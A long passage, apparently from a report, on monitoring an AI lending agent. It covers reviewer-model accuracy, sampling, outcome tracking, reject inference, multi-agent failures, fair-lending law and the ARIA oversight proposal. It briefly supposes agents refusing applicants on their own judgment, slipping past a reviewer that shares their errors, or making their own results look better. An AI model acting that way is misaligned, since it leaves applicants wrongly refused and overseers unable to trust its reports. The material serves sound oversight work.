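Rearranging gives:

*p* = (flagged rate − *a*) / (*d* − *a*) = (0.0244 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.005

This recovers the true violation rate of 0.5%, but the result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. The same 244 flags would imply about 27 violations instead of 50 if the false-alarm rate were 2.2%, and 106 if it were 1.5%.

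Having people check the flags is safer. If they confirm 45 violations and the reviewer detects 90% of all violations, the total is 45 / 0.9, or 50, whatever the false-alarm rate. The lender still needs to know the detection rate, because 45 confirmed violations would mean a total of 75 if the reviewer caught only 60%. It can estimate the rate by testing the reviewer on cases in which experts have already found violations. Invented violations may be easier to spot than real ones, so testing with them could overstate the rate. The lender should repeat the test whenever the reviewer's model or instructions change.

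### Sampling the cases nobody flagged

Five violations remain among the 9,756 decisions that the reviewer didn't flag. If staff read a random 500 of them, each missed violation has about a 5.1% chance of being in the sample. The chance that the sample contains at least one is:

1 − (1 − 500/9,756)⁵ ≈ 23%

In about three months out of four, the sample would include none of the five violations the reviewer had missed. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one in a single month, staff would need to read about 4,400 files, which would take 1,100 hours at 15 minutes each.

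The smaller sample is still worth taking because the chance of finding at least one miss rises to about 96% over twelve such months. It is also much more likely to reveal a miss by a poor reviewer than by a good one. A reviewer that caught only a third of the 50 violations would miss about 33 a month, and a sample of 500 would have an 82% chance of including at least one of them.

Staff must choose these cases at random. If they choose files that look suspicious, they may find more violations, but they can't use the results to estimate how many the reviewer missed. They should also read the original documents before they see the agent's summary, or they may repeat its mistakes.

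### How accurate are reviewer models?

A 90% detection rate may be optimistic. The reviewer Huyut tested cut policy violations by only a third, though a stronger model, or a different model from the agent's, might do better.

False alarms may also be more common than 2%. The model that judged agents in *CXBench* disagreed with a human expert on about one run in eight. Those disagreements could go in either direction. But if the lender's reviewer wrongly flagged one compliant decision in eight, it would raise about 1,244 false alarms a month, and staff would probably stop reading them carefully.

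A model that reviews an agent's work may make the same mistakes as the agent, even if the two come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a task screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same provider tended to make similar mistakes, but so did the larger and more accurate models from different providers. These tests didn't involve reviewing an agent's work, so the 60% doesn't directly measure how often a reviewer would miss an agent's mistake, but it is good evidence against assuming that two models fail independently.

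If the lender adds a second reviewer with the same error rates and checks any case that either one flags, the benefit depends on how often the two make the same mistakes. If their mistakes were independent, the second would catch, on average, 4.5 of the 5 violations that the first missed, but the number of false alarms would rise from 199 to 394. If they misread cases in exactly the same way, the second would catch none of the missed violations.

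Giving the reviewer different information is likely to help more than using a different brand of model. The FSB similarly considers benchmarking most useful when the comparison system uses different data or methods. A reviewer that reads only the agent's summary can't detect a bonus that the summary left out, however capable the reviewer is. The lender should give the reviewer the payslips and the record of tool calls.

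### What firms have put into production

The FSB's June draft contains some of the most useful published accounts of how financial firms use AI. It doesn't name the firms, so outsiders can't check the figures.

One large international bank built an agent that looks for new patterns of fraud and proposes rules to detect them. The bank's own engineers built it in three months, on top of systems that already monitored more than 80 million signals a day. Fraud analysts must review and approve every proposed rule before it takes effect. This is a sensible place for a human check, because analysts have time to read each rule but not each of the millions of payments it applies to.

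According to the FSB, the agent "contributed to developing or updating" three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules. The law firm Skadden wrote in its summary of the draft that the system "drives 75%" of the rules. That is a stronger claim, because the FSB's figure would include an analyst's rule to which the agent suggested one small change. The FSB also credits the agent with helping to reduce fraud losses by over 20% in the first half of the bank's 2026 financial year, compared with a year earlier, though other changes could have contributed to that fall. The FSB doesn't report how many proposed rules analysts rejected or how many legitimate payments the new rules blocked, which would show much more about the agent's behaviour.

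A medium-sized commercial bank uses generative AI to extract figures and draft credit proposals for small-business loans. A preliminary proposal used to take more than a day to prepare and now takes 15 minutes. The system extracted financial data with just over 80% accuracy, and credit approvers rated more than 70% of its text as valuable reference material. At 80% accuracy, if a file needed five figures and errors were independent, only about a third of files would have all five right (0.8⁵), so approvers can't treat the drafts as finished work. The bank also reports that the system matched human reviewers at spotting inconsistencies and possible fraud, but only in test cases.

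The third example is a large insurer that receives about 4,000 requests a month for preliminary underwriting assessments. Its system drafts each assessment in about 45 seconds, and the underwriting team reviews the draft. Staff used to take one to three days. The case study reports the time saved but no error rate.

All three systems prepare work for people to approve, so none closely matches the example lender's agent. Most of the more autonomous systems have only been announced. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that JPMorgan's chief analytics officer, Derek Waldron, has described plans to deploy agents in 2026 that can run for hours. He added that longer-running agents were not ready for corporate use because of security concerns. His remarks are evidence of what the bank intends to do, but not of how well it can monitor such agents.

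Another bank in the FSB's draft uses machine learning to warn it about small businesses in difficulty. In 2022 the system identified over 95% of the loans that went bad, at least three months before the borrowers had trouble paying. The FSB doesn't report how many healthy businesses the system also flagged. That number matters because a system that flagged every borrower would have identified 100% of the bad loans. A lender whose vendor advertises a reviewer that catches 95% of violations should ask how many compliant decisions the reviewer flagged in the same test, and who determined which decisions were violations.

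## Monitoring by outcomes

Outcome-aware monitoring links each of an agent's decisions to what later happened to the customer, the firm or the transaction. Banks already check loan warning systems this way, since a bank can say that its system identified 95% of bad loans only after seeing which loans went bad. Tracking outcomes can reveal faults that behavioural signals miss. For example, an agent could make its usual eight tool calls and refer its usual 12% of cases, but still approve people who can't repay.

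### Defining outcomes and joining them to decisions

The lender first decides which outcomes matter, and to whom. It cares most about defaults. Its customers also care about loans they can repay only by skipping the rent, so the lender should also count repeated late payments and upheld complaints. The law requires timely refusal notices with accurate reasons, and the lender can count how many notices were late or gave inaccurate reasons.

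Each outcome needs an exact definition and a date by which the lender will know it. The lender could define a default as a payment 90 days overdue at any time in a loan's first 12 months. It would then treat each month's 4,000 loans as a cohort and judge every cohort at the same age.

Without a fixed age, the figures can mislead badly. Suppose that after six months 45 loans in a cohort have defaulted and 55 borrowers have repaid early. The default rate among finished loans is 45%, but only 1.1% of the cohort has defaulted. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), an estimate from the known cases is merely out of date if the delay is unrelated to the model or the result, but it is biased if bad results arrive sooner than good ones.

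The lender uses the case number in its audit trail to match outcomes to decisions. Cases that fail to match need attention because they are rarely a random sample. Suppose the lender gives a loan a new account number whenever it renegotiates the terms. If 80 of 4,000 loans then fail to match, and those 80 include 30 of the 100 defaults, the measured default rate is 70 / 3,920, or 1.8%, instead of 2.5%.

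The PRA met 21 firms in October 2025 to discuss AI and machine learning. According to its slides, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), the firms generally monitored important models more often but set no numerical limits in their policies. The PRA also thought that checking every six months might be too infrequent for models that adjust themselves. The lender could set a numerical limit using its usual default rate of 2.5%. At that rate, a cohort of 4,000 averages 100 defaults, with a standard deviation of √(4,000 × 0.025 × 0.975), or about 10, so a limit three standard deviations above the average would be 130 defaults.

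Finally, someone has to act on the findings. If the extra defaults come mainly from applicants with bonuses, the analysts should check how the document model reads income. If they come from applicants just under the 40% ceiling, the credit committee should reconsider the ceiling. If they are spread evenly, the data scientists may need to raise all of the default model's estimates.

Other kinds of work need different outcomes. In the table, the times for fraud and claims follow the ranges in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026), and the other times are rough estimates.

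| Work | Main outcomes | When known | Early indicator | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | Default, hardship, upheld complaints | A year or more | Missed first payment | Whether refused applicants would have repaid |
| Fraud holds | Fraud stopped, honest payments delayed | Days to weeks | Customers who call to confirm a payment | Whether some blocked payments were honest |
| Money-laundering alerts | Confirmed suspicion, missed laundering | Weeks for an investigator's view, years for proof | Share of alerts that investigators escalate | Laundering among cleared alerts |
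| Insurance claims | Correct payment, successful appeals | Months to years | Reopened claims | Valid claims that customers abandon |
| Customer service | Problem solved, no financial loss | Days to weeks | A second contact within a week | Customers who give up |

### Waiting a year for defaults

Suppose a fault raises the default rate from 2.5% to 3.5%, so the cohort has 140 defaults where the lender expected 100. The difference is about four standard deviations, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. But the lender can't be certain of the number until a year has passed, and by then it has made 48,000 more loans. If the fault affected all of them, they will produce about 480 extra defaults.

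Solozobov calls the time between a decision and its outcome the "blind period". Regulated firms then need more time to respond, because they must test and approve a correction before deploying it.

An early indicator is an event that a firm can observe sooner than the final outcome and use in its place. The lender could use missed first payments, which normally affect 1.5% of loans, or 60 in a cohort. Suppose the same fault raises the rate to 2.1%, or 84 loans. The standard deviation is about 7.7 loans, so this is about three standard deviations above normal, and the lender sees it within two months. By then it has made 8,000 more loans, which will lead to about 80 extra defaults. Acting on the indicator would avoid the other 400.

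The lender also has to decide how late a payment must be before it counts. *JevRisk* (2026) notes that the European Banking Authority gives 5 to 30 days overdue as an example of early arrears. Counting from day five gives an earlier signal but includes more people who simply forgot to pay.

An early indicator is useful only while it predicts the outcome as it usually does. The lender should check several years of past monthly cohorts to confirm that those with more missed first payments also had more defaults. Even then, the indicator can be wrong in either direction. Borrowers whose income the lender overstated might make their first payments from a bonus and default in month eight, so defaults would rise while missed first payments stayed normal. If the lender moved its payment date to just before payday, missed first payments would rise even though borrowers were no more likely to default.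 A breach of this limit is a good reason to investigate and perhaps restrict the agent, but it doesn't prove the agent is at fault.

### What would refused applicants have done?

Waiting longer doesn't show a lender which applicants it was wrong to refuse. It may eventually see a default on a loan it shouldn't have approved, but it can't observe whether someone would have repaid a loan they never received.

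Refused applicants can greatly outnumber borrowers. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses records from the US online lender LendingClub. In the study's 2012 sample, LendingClub issued 53,367 loans and refused 337,277 applications. About 16% of the loans defaulted. LendingClub refused all 180,903 applications from people with credit scores below 660, so nobody can estimate from these data alone how those applicants would have repaid. The example lender has the same problem above its 40% ceiling.

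Reject inference means estimating how refused applicants would have behaved. The simplest method uses the repayment records of similar people who got loans. This assumes that the lender's files contain everything that influenced its decisions. If loan officers also refused people who seemed evasive on the phone, an approved applicant with the same income and credit score isn't a fair comparison.

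*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) compared nine ways of correcting a credit-scoring model for the absence of refused applicants from its data. The test was unusually good because the lender, Monedo, had approved some loans at random. Five of the methods did worse overall than ignoring the refused applicants. Treating every refusal as a default did worst, raising the share of bad loans among those the model would approve from 23.9% to 31.4%. The best method, which was Kozodoi and colleagues' own, lowered it to 22.1%.

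Their results for monitoring were more encouraging. When they judged a model only by applicants the lender had accepted, their estimate of the bad-loan rate was typically off by 3.6 percentage points. They then gave each refused applicant an estimated risk, drew many possible sets of outcomes from those estimates, and calculated the model's performance on all applicants. This cut the typical error to 1.3 points. The method depends on the estimated risks, but in their simulations even poor estimates were better than leaving refused applicants out.

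Statisticians have tried to avoid such guesses with a "shadow variable", a fact that predicts default but is unrelated to the decision once the other facts and the outcome are taken into account. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, found no usable shadow variable in either of two credit-scoring applications. He argues that this is to be expected, because a lender will already have used any recorded fact that helps predict default.

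The lender can get better evidence by approving a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. About 400 applicants a month have ratios between 40% and 45% and otherwise qualify. Suppose the lender approves 50 of them each month for a year, and 30 of the 600 default. The default rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.4% to 7.1%, which suggests that the ceiling excludes riskier borrowers. But the lender would have made 30 loans, against its own policy, to people who couldn't repay them. The credit committee would have to approve the trial as an exception to policy, and the lender should keep the loans small.

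Having staff review a random sample of refusals is safer. If they read 200 of the month's 6,000 refusals and find four based on a wrong figure, about 120 of the 6,000 may have the same error, though the true number could be from about 30 to 300. Such a review can find misread documents and misapplied rules, but it can't show whether an applicant correctly refused under the lender's policy would have repaid.

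### When the agent changes the outcome

An agent's actions can also change the outcomes the firm uses to judge it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives the example of a lender that approves an applicant it considers risky, but at a higher interest rate. The higher rate increases her payments, which makes default more likely and can make the lender's original prediction look more accurate than it was.

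The example lender's agent could also make results look too good. Suppose it starts reminding borrowers about their first payment. Missed first payments fall, but the borrowers' finances haven't improved, so the lender can no longer interpret this early indicator as it did before. The lender could keep a random 10% of borrowers, or 400 a month, out of the reminder programme for comparison. But it would need about nine months to gather enough loans to detect a rise in missed first payments from 1.5% to 2.1% at three standard deviations, so the indicator would lose most of its speed.

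When a bank blocks a payment as suspected fraud, it may never learn whether the payment was legitimate. *SR-Fraud* (2026) describes a system that used a substitute for these missing outcomes and compared the results with those from the true outcomes. Compared with a fixed model, the system caught 12.3 percentage points more of the fraud with the substitute and 15.0 points more with the true outcomes. The substitute was therefore useful for setting overall policy, but it didn't show whether any particular blocked payment was fraudulent.

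This problem is most dangerous when a firm uses the mistakes it can see to improve the agent. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) describes an experiment with a credit pipeline in which analysts reviewed every flagged case but only 5% of the cases the system cleared. Suppose that out of 500 cases an agent wrongly flags 40 and wrongly clears 10. The analysts would see all 40 false alarms but, on average, only 0.5 of the 10 missed cases. Anyone working from the mistakes they found would loosen the check, and the next round of reviews would appear to confirm that this was right.

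A firm can protect itself by testing each proposed change on a separate set of cases with known answers, including cases the system missed. It should also weight its samples. If analysts read 5% of cleared cases and find one miss, that miss represents about 20 among all cleared cases.

### Estimating results without waiting for them

A firm can use a model's own predictions to estimate the model's performance before any outcomes arrive. If the default model gives the 4,000 approved applicants an average risk of 2.5%, the lender can expect 100 defaults. The software company NannyML offers confidence-based performance estimation, which uses a similar idea to estimate how many of a model's decisions are right.

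This works only while the predictions remain accurate on average. If the document model overstates incomes, the default model may still predict 100 defaults when 140 will occur. Solozobov notes that such estimates usually overstate a model's performance when the link between applicants' characteristics and their behaviour has changed, so the firm may not be warned when it needs to be.

Many firms instead check whether their applicants have changed, using the population stability index. For each group of applicants, the firm takes the group's current share *a* and its share at approval *e*, and adds up:

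(*a* − *e*) × ln(*a* / *e*)

By convention, an index above 0.2 means a significant shift. In the earlier example of input drift, self-employed applicants rose from 10% to 25% of all applicants. The index would be 0.165, too low for an alarm, although the lender's referrals rose by a quarter. The index also can't show whether a change in applicants will lead to more defaults.

Solozobov tested a combination of such signals on about 590,000 card transactions, with artificial changes and blind periods of 30 to 180 days. The signals detected every change that affected the transactions' visible features. They missed the changes in which transactions looked the same as before but a different set of them was fraudulent. Better software couldn't detect such a change without outcomes or further assumptions, because the data contain no trace of it. The example lender would have the same problem if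 the same kinds of applicants began to default more often.

Solozobov also gives a firm's evidence a single quality score from 0 to 1 and suggests a minimum of 0.5. The score had fallen to 0.418 after 60 days, even without any change in fraud. He tuned it for fraud, where patterns change quickly, so a lender that waits a year for outcomes would have to recalibrate it first.

### Checking every month without constant false alarms

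Suppose the lender tests missed first payments every month and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. Even if nothing is wrong all year, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹²).

Sequential tests allow repeated looks. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) introduced one that detects a harmful rise in a model's errors and works even when outcomes arrive late. In a simple version for the lender, a running total starts at 1. Each month, the lender multiplies it by how much more likely that month's result would be at a 2.1% rate than at the normal 1.5%. If *m* borrowers miss their first payment, the multiplier is:

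(0.021 / 0.015)^*m* × (0.979 / 0.985)^(4,000 − *m*)

If the true rate stays at 1.5%, the total has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the lender checks it. With 84 missed payments in a month, the multiplier is about 76, which triggers the alarm immediately. With 78, the multiplier is 9.8, which is below 20, but a second month with 78 would bring the total to 96.

An ordinary month with 60 missed payments has a multiplier of about 0.02, so such months make the test slower to react. After three of them, a rise to 84 missed payments a month would take four months to trigger the alarm. The lender can also start a new test each month, but it then loses the 5% guarantee. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) includes a restarting rule that guarantees only that the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 months.

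The calculation assumes that borrowers default independently, so the closure of one large factory could set off the alarm. A genuine rise in defaults doesn't show that the agent is at fault either, because more borrowers default in a recession even if the default model still ranks them correctly.

Xu addresses this by testing separately how many events occur and whether the model's scores still predict which loans they involve. He used records of 1.3 million US mortgages from Freddie Mac, with early repayment as the event instead of default. In the data from January 2016 to August 2025, the number of early repayments went outside its limits in January 2018, but the test for whether the scores had become too weak never raised an alarm. A team that tracked only the number of repayments might have replaced a model that only needed its estimates adjusted.

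In April 2018, a more sensitive rule detected that scores from a model nobody had retrained since 2015 had become less informative, though they stayed within Xu's limit. The lender could make a similar comparison. The economy is a plausible cause if the 40 extra defaults come from all kinds of borrowers, but the document model is a much more likely one if 30 of those borrowers had bonuses on their payslips.

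No test of past results can guarantee that next month's results will be acceptable. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) acknowledges this limit for its own method, which makes few assumptions about how conditions might change.

### Should outcomes replace explanations?

Despite these difficulties, firms want supervisors to rely more on outcomes. The participants in the Bank of England (2026) roundtables who doubted traditional validation asked only for "greater emphasis" on outcomes. The stronger position that outcomes should replace inspection of a model's inner workings also deserves consideration.

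Some good evidence supports monitoring by outcomes. The PRA warns in its slides that SHAP, LIME and other popular methods of estimating how much each input contributed to a model's predictions are likely to mislead. These methods assume that the inputs are unrelated, but an applicant's income and credit limit, for example, usually rise together. In the PRA's comparison, an input that ranked 35th in true importance appeared near the top of some methods' lists. A firm that relied on such a list could spend months examining an input that matters little. Customers also care more about whether they were treated correctly than about how the model works.

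A lender's outcome data is much weaker evidence than a drug trial, because the trial assigns patients at random and follows both groups, while the lender follows only the people it approved. Supporters might still point out that doctors have long prescribed some drugs on the strength of trials without knowing how the drugs work.

A lender can also have good outcomes while its agent makes decisions for unlawful reasons. Suppose the agent discounts income because it comes from part-time work, which Regulation B forbids, and the lender refuses hundreds of part-time workers who should have qualified. The refused applicants have no loans to default on, so the lender's default rate stays normal or even improves. Comparing groups of customers, which a later section covers, might reveal the pattern, but the lender would still need to know the reason for each refusal.

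Random variation can also hide faults. The outdated server described earlier wrongly approved 100 loans a month. If those borrowers default at 5%, twice the normal rate, the cohort has two or three extra defaults, too few to notice when normal variation is about 10. An auditor who inspects the server's settings would find the fault in minutes.

Outcomes provide little reassurance about rare, severe harm. If a lender made 48,000 loans in a year and its agent never sent one customer's bank statements to another, the lender could conclude only that the error rate was below about 1 in 16,000, which would still allow about three such errors a year. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) argues that averages create false confidence in agents used for regulated work, and it treats variation in their behaviour as itself a signal.

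UK regulators and industry members have mostly asked for evidence of both outcomes and how AI systems work. National Law Review reports that the FCA's examples of good practice include testing and monitoring consumer outcomes and ensuring that firms can explain decisions. At the Artificial Intelligence Consortium's June 2026 meeting, members stressed outcome-based validation but also wanted documentation that auditors can check and tests of both the whole system and its parts. James Towner of the supplier ArvatoConnect told Retail Banker International that outcomes become harder to demonstrate as AI takes more decisions, and that the FCA should give firms clearer guidance on how to demonstrate them.

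The firms are right that supervisors shouldn't demand an explanation of a language model's inner workings, because nobody can reliably give one. But a lender can explain a decision without explaining the model, as it could with the refusal at 41.3%. Outcomes can help the lender judge whether 40% was a sensible ceiling. If the agent could refuse people on its own judgment, outcomes would be a poor substitute for reasons, because those refusals would produce no repayment records.

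## Monitoring several models that act together

When defaults rise, the lender may find no component at fault, because each one works as it did when its owner tested it and the harm comes from how they interact.

### How sound components fail jointly

One component can pass an error to the next. The lender's data scientists validated the default model on incomes that staff had checked by hand, but in live use the incomes come from the document model. Suppose a payslip is blurred, and the document model gives only a 60% probability that it reads $5,000 and not $3,000. If it passes on the $5,000 without the probability, the default model and the rules service will both use the figure as if it were certain. The lender should test each component on the real output of the one before it, and send doubtful figures to a person.

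The agent and its reviewer model might also make the same mistakes if both rely on the same credit file or the same vendor's model. Members of the Artificial Intelligence Consortium said in February 2026 that shared dependencies can cause correlated failures within and between firms, even where the underlying models differ. In June, members added that some errors may spread so gradually that they show up only when someone compares firms. If three lenders rent the same document model and it misreads one employer's payslips, all three may refuse the same people, and each will know only about its own refusals.

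An early stage also determines which cases reach later stages. Suppose the document check rejects 600 of 1,000 self-employed applicants because their bank deposits are irregular. The default model then scores only the 400 with regular deposits, and its results for self-employed people look excellent. If the lender later relaxes the document check, the model's predictions for the other 600 may be wrong, even though the model hasn't changed.

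Adding agents creates further problems because one agent may act on what another records. Suppose the lender uses one agent to answer borrowers' questions and another to collect late payments, and both write to the customer record. A borrower asks what would happen if she paid a week late, and the service agent notes that she is worried about payments. The collections agent reads the note and calls her three times. When she stops answering, it records her as unresponsive. If the default model uses the record, it will rate her as riskier when she next applies. The lender's calls will have produced much of the evidence against her, even though every entry is true.

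The two agents can also have conflicting goals. The service agent, which the lender judges on how quickly it resolves questions, might grant a borrower a payment holiday, while the collections agent, judged on money recovered, might demand the payment anyway. The agents' combined permissions can also make fraud possible. If one agent may change a customer's bank details and another may pay out a loan, a fraudster who deceives the first can collect the money from the second.

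### Drawing the dependency map

A dependency map shows what each component relies on and what relies on it. The lender can draw one by working backwards from the booked loan, recording what each component read and who or what wrote that input. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) recommends recording where agents delegate work, exchange messages or share memory, models, data, tools or feedback. The map should also show the order of the steps, since Han's experiments with one to fifty agents suggest that rearranging agents can change decisions even when the model stays the same.

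A map based only on design documents will omit links that engineers added later. The audit trail records what each component read, so the lender can look for these links there. The lender can also enter a false income in a test copy of the system and see which later results change. If the collections agent behaves differently but the map shows no route from payslips to collections, the map is incomplete.

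The lender can then choose measures for the whole workflow alongside those for its parts:

| Link on the map | Measure for the parts | Measure for the whole workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Payslip figures feed the default model and rules service | Share of figures the document model reads correctly | Share of decisions that staff would also reach from the original documents |
| The agent and its reviewer use one vendor's model | Error rate of each | Share of planted errors that get past both |
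| Several agents write to the customer record | Accuracy of each agent's notes | Share of refusals that depend on an agent's earlier note |
| The service and collections agents contact the same borrowers | Questions resolved and money recovered | Borrowers who receive contradictory messages within 30 days |
| The document check decides who reaches the default model | Pass rate at each stage | Approval rate for each group, from application to loan |

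When ownership is split between teams, nobody may feel responsible for the last column, so whoever is responsible for the whole action should own it. Most of these measures are also available long before data on defaults.

### Three passing stages and an unequal result

Suppose an application must pass a document check, the default model and the debt-to-income rule. At each stage, 75% of the group A applicants who reach it pass, compared with 67.5% of those from group B. The ratio of the two rates is 0.90, so an alarm set to go off below 0.80 isn't triggered at any stage.

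| | Group A | Group B | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 8,000 | 2,000 | |
| Pass the document check | 6,000 | 1,350 | 0.90 |
| Pass the default model | 4,500 | 911 | 0.90 |
| Pass the debt-to-income rule and get a loan | 3,375 | 615 | 0.90 |
| Loans as a share of applications | 42.2% | 30.8% | 0.73 |

The overall approval rates are 0.75³ (42%) for group A and 0.675³ (31%) for group B, a ratio of 0.9³, or 0.73. If group B had the same approval rate as group A, about 844 of its members would get loans each month instead of 615.

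The lender could raise the alarm threshold at each stage to 0.93, roughly the cube root of 0.80, but it would have to change the threshold whenever it added a stage. Comparing applications with loans is simpler and more reliable.

The rates multiply here because each covers only the people who reached that stage. If three teams instead tested their own stages on all 10,000 applicants, they could report the same pass rates, 75% for group A and 67.5% for group B, even when the overall results were very different. If all three stages rejected the same people, the overall ratio would be 0.90. If nobody failed more than one stage, 25% of group A and 2.5% of group B would get loans, a ratio of 0.10.

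An overall pass rate can also hide a fault in one stage. Suppose the document check passes 75% of group A and 50% of group B, and a later stage passes 50% of those who remain in group A and 75% of those who remain in group B. Both groups have an overall pass rate of 37.5%, but the document check may still be rejecting people in group B whose documents are valid. The lender needs to measure the pass rate at each stage as well as overall.

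The 0.80 threshold, often called the four-fifths rule, is a rule of thumb from US employment practice that federal guidelines on employee selection adopted in 1978. It is not a safe harbour in lending, so a lender's practice can still be unlawful with a ratio of 0.85. With this many applicants, the gap behind the 0.73 ratio is more than nine standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. With only 40 applicants in group B, it would be about one and a half. The ratio still doesn't prove discrimination, because the groups may differ in income or debt. The lender should compare applicants with similar finances, find the input behind the gap, and check whether another rule would predict default as well with a smaller gap.

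A lender may not know who belongs to which group, because Regulation B generally bars it from asking personal-loan applicants about their race or sex. Lenders often estimate this information from names and addresses instead. Mistakes in these estimates make the gap between groups look smaller than it is if they are unrelated to who gets a loan. For example, if the estimates put 400 people from each group in the other, the measured ratio rises from 0.73 to 0.79.

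### US lending law at the end of 2026

A practice has a disparate impact when it treats everyone alike on paper but disproportionately harms a protected group. Where the law allows, a lender can be liable for disparate impact even if it didn't intend to discriminate. Regulation B had referred to this "effects test" since 1977, according to the NCLC, a consumer-law group that represents plaintiffs in one of the lawsuits described below.

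In April 2026 the CFPB removed the test, saying for the first time that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the agency had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The change took effect on 21 July. National Law Review's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and “Unfair Discrimination” Theories* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped pursuing these claims. At the end of 2026, neither agency would therefore treat the 0.73 by itself as a violation of the Act, though intentional discrimination remained illegal.

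The courts may disagree with the agencies. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington in May over the CFPB's revised ECOA rule, but did not ask the judge to suspend it in the meantime. Written arguments run until 12 January 2027 (Mondaq, 2026, *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*). In November, the CFPB asked the judge to uphold the rule (Perera, 2026, *CFPB Says Anti-Bias Rule Rollback Tracks Fair Lending Law*). Two more groups sued in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

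Other laws still apply. The Fair Housing Act can cover home-repair loans, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that it allows disparate-impact claims. The CFPB notes that state laws on disparate impact are unchanged, according to KPMG (2026). American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* points out that California, Massachusetts and New Jersey have strict anti-discrimination rules. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general said in September they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending.

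If a court strikes down the CFPB's rule, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) protects a lender for what it did in good-faith conformity with the rule while it was in force. *ECOA's Safe Harbor*, in the National Law Review, cautions that what "good faith" and "conformity" would mean here is uncertain. The protection covers claims under ECOA, not under state law.

A lender that stopped measuring group differences would be taking a risk, because unequal outcomes can still help prove intent. The Small Business Administration kept that use of the data when it dropped disparate impact from its rules under a different civil rights law, according to National Law Review's *SBA Drops Disparate Impact but Says Workforce Data Can Still Prove Intent*. Group comparisons can also reveal ordinary faults, such as a document model that misreads payslips from employers where many members of group B work.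 In the UK, the FCA gives testing outcomes across customer groups, including vulnerable customers, as an example of good practice, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026).

### The ARIA proposal

De la Chica Rodríguez and his co-authors, who work at the bank Santander, argue that firms mostly check AI one component at a time, while many of their legal duties concern the combined result. They use the term "constitutional non-compositionality" for cases in which every component keeps its own rules and the group still breaks a collective one. They prove that this can happen with a small example. Two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy, but one has short credit histories, so estimates of its creditworthiness are less certain. Each component subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

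score = estimated creditworthiness − caution × uncertainty

If two applicants have the same estimate of 0.50 but different uncertainties, 0.30 and 0.65 as in the simulation, a caution setting of 0.3 gives them scores of 0.41 and 0.305. With a pass mark of 0.35, the component approves the first and refuses the second. The component's own check doesn't detect this difference, because it only tests whether equal scores receive equal decisions, which they always do.

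In the simulation, 200 such components became steadily more cautious in response to a shared signal about losses. Over 400 steps, the average gap in approval rates widened from 5 to 41 percentage points, but no component failed its check. A second version reduced some components' authority and corrected their behaviour whenever the gap exceeded 5 points. This held the gap at 5.2 points.

The simulation is weaker evidence of joint failure than it appears, because each component was already harsher on people with short histories. Comparing approval rates at a single component could have exposed the problem, whereas every stage in the three-stage example passes such a test. The simulation mainly shows that checking whether people with equal scores are treated equally is not enough. The simulated monitor also knew the true gap immediately, while a real lender would have to estimate it.

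ARIA, the paper's proposed architecture, has six capabilities: writing versioned policy, monitoring agents' combined behaviour, limiting their authority, intervening while they run, revising policy after incidents and keeping human overseers competent. Each agent has one of five levels of authority. A good record can support a promotion, but a person must approve it. Signs of drift can trigger an immediate downgrade.

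To monitor combined behaviour, de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose a statistic that compares the observed mix of decisions with the expected mix:

*M*₂ = 1 − *D* / ln 2

Here *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. *M*₂ is 1 if the two mixes are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. Suppose the lender expects 35% automatic approvals, 53% automatic refusals and 12% referrals. If referrals fall to 7% and automatic refusals rise to 58%, *M*₂ falls only to 0.994. The same fall in referrals set off the daily alert described earlier, so the lender would have to set the threshold for *M*₂ very carefully. *M*₂ would not change if the agent refused 100 more part-time workers and approved 100 more full-time ones, because the overall mix would stay the same.

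In a second simulation, *M*₂ warned a median of 65 steps before a visible violation, compared with 12 for a monitor that counted forbidden actions. The researchers designed the drift to change the mix of permitted actions for 70 steps before forbidden ones increased, so this advantage was largely built in.

Nobody has reported testing ARIA in a firm. The paper presents it as a research agenda, not as evidence that Santander uses such a system. It proposes field trials that would compare *M*₂ with simpler drift measures and count the delays and false interventions ARIA causes. It also proposes that outside academics be free to publish the results, whatever they are, because a bank has an incentive to find that its own design works.

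### Testing the parts and the whole without testing everything

Members of the Artificial Intelligence Consortium wanted firms to test both the whole system and its parts. They noted that someone can update one model without changing the others. Testing the whole system can show that an update has made the results worse, and testing the parts can help find the fault. The Bank of England and the FCA convene the consortium but have not adopted the members' views as policy.

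Testing every combination of components quickly becomes impractical, since five components can form 26 combinations of two or more and ten can form 1,013. Tracing cases from start to finish also takes staff time. At 45 minutes each, 100 cases a month would take 75 hours. Consortium members also worried that firms often classify generative AI systems as high-risk under the PRA's model risk principles, which leaves little room to match controls to the actual risk. They suggested taking mitigating factors into account.

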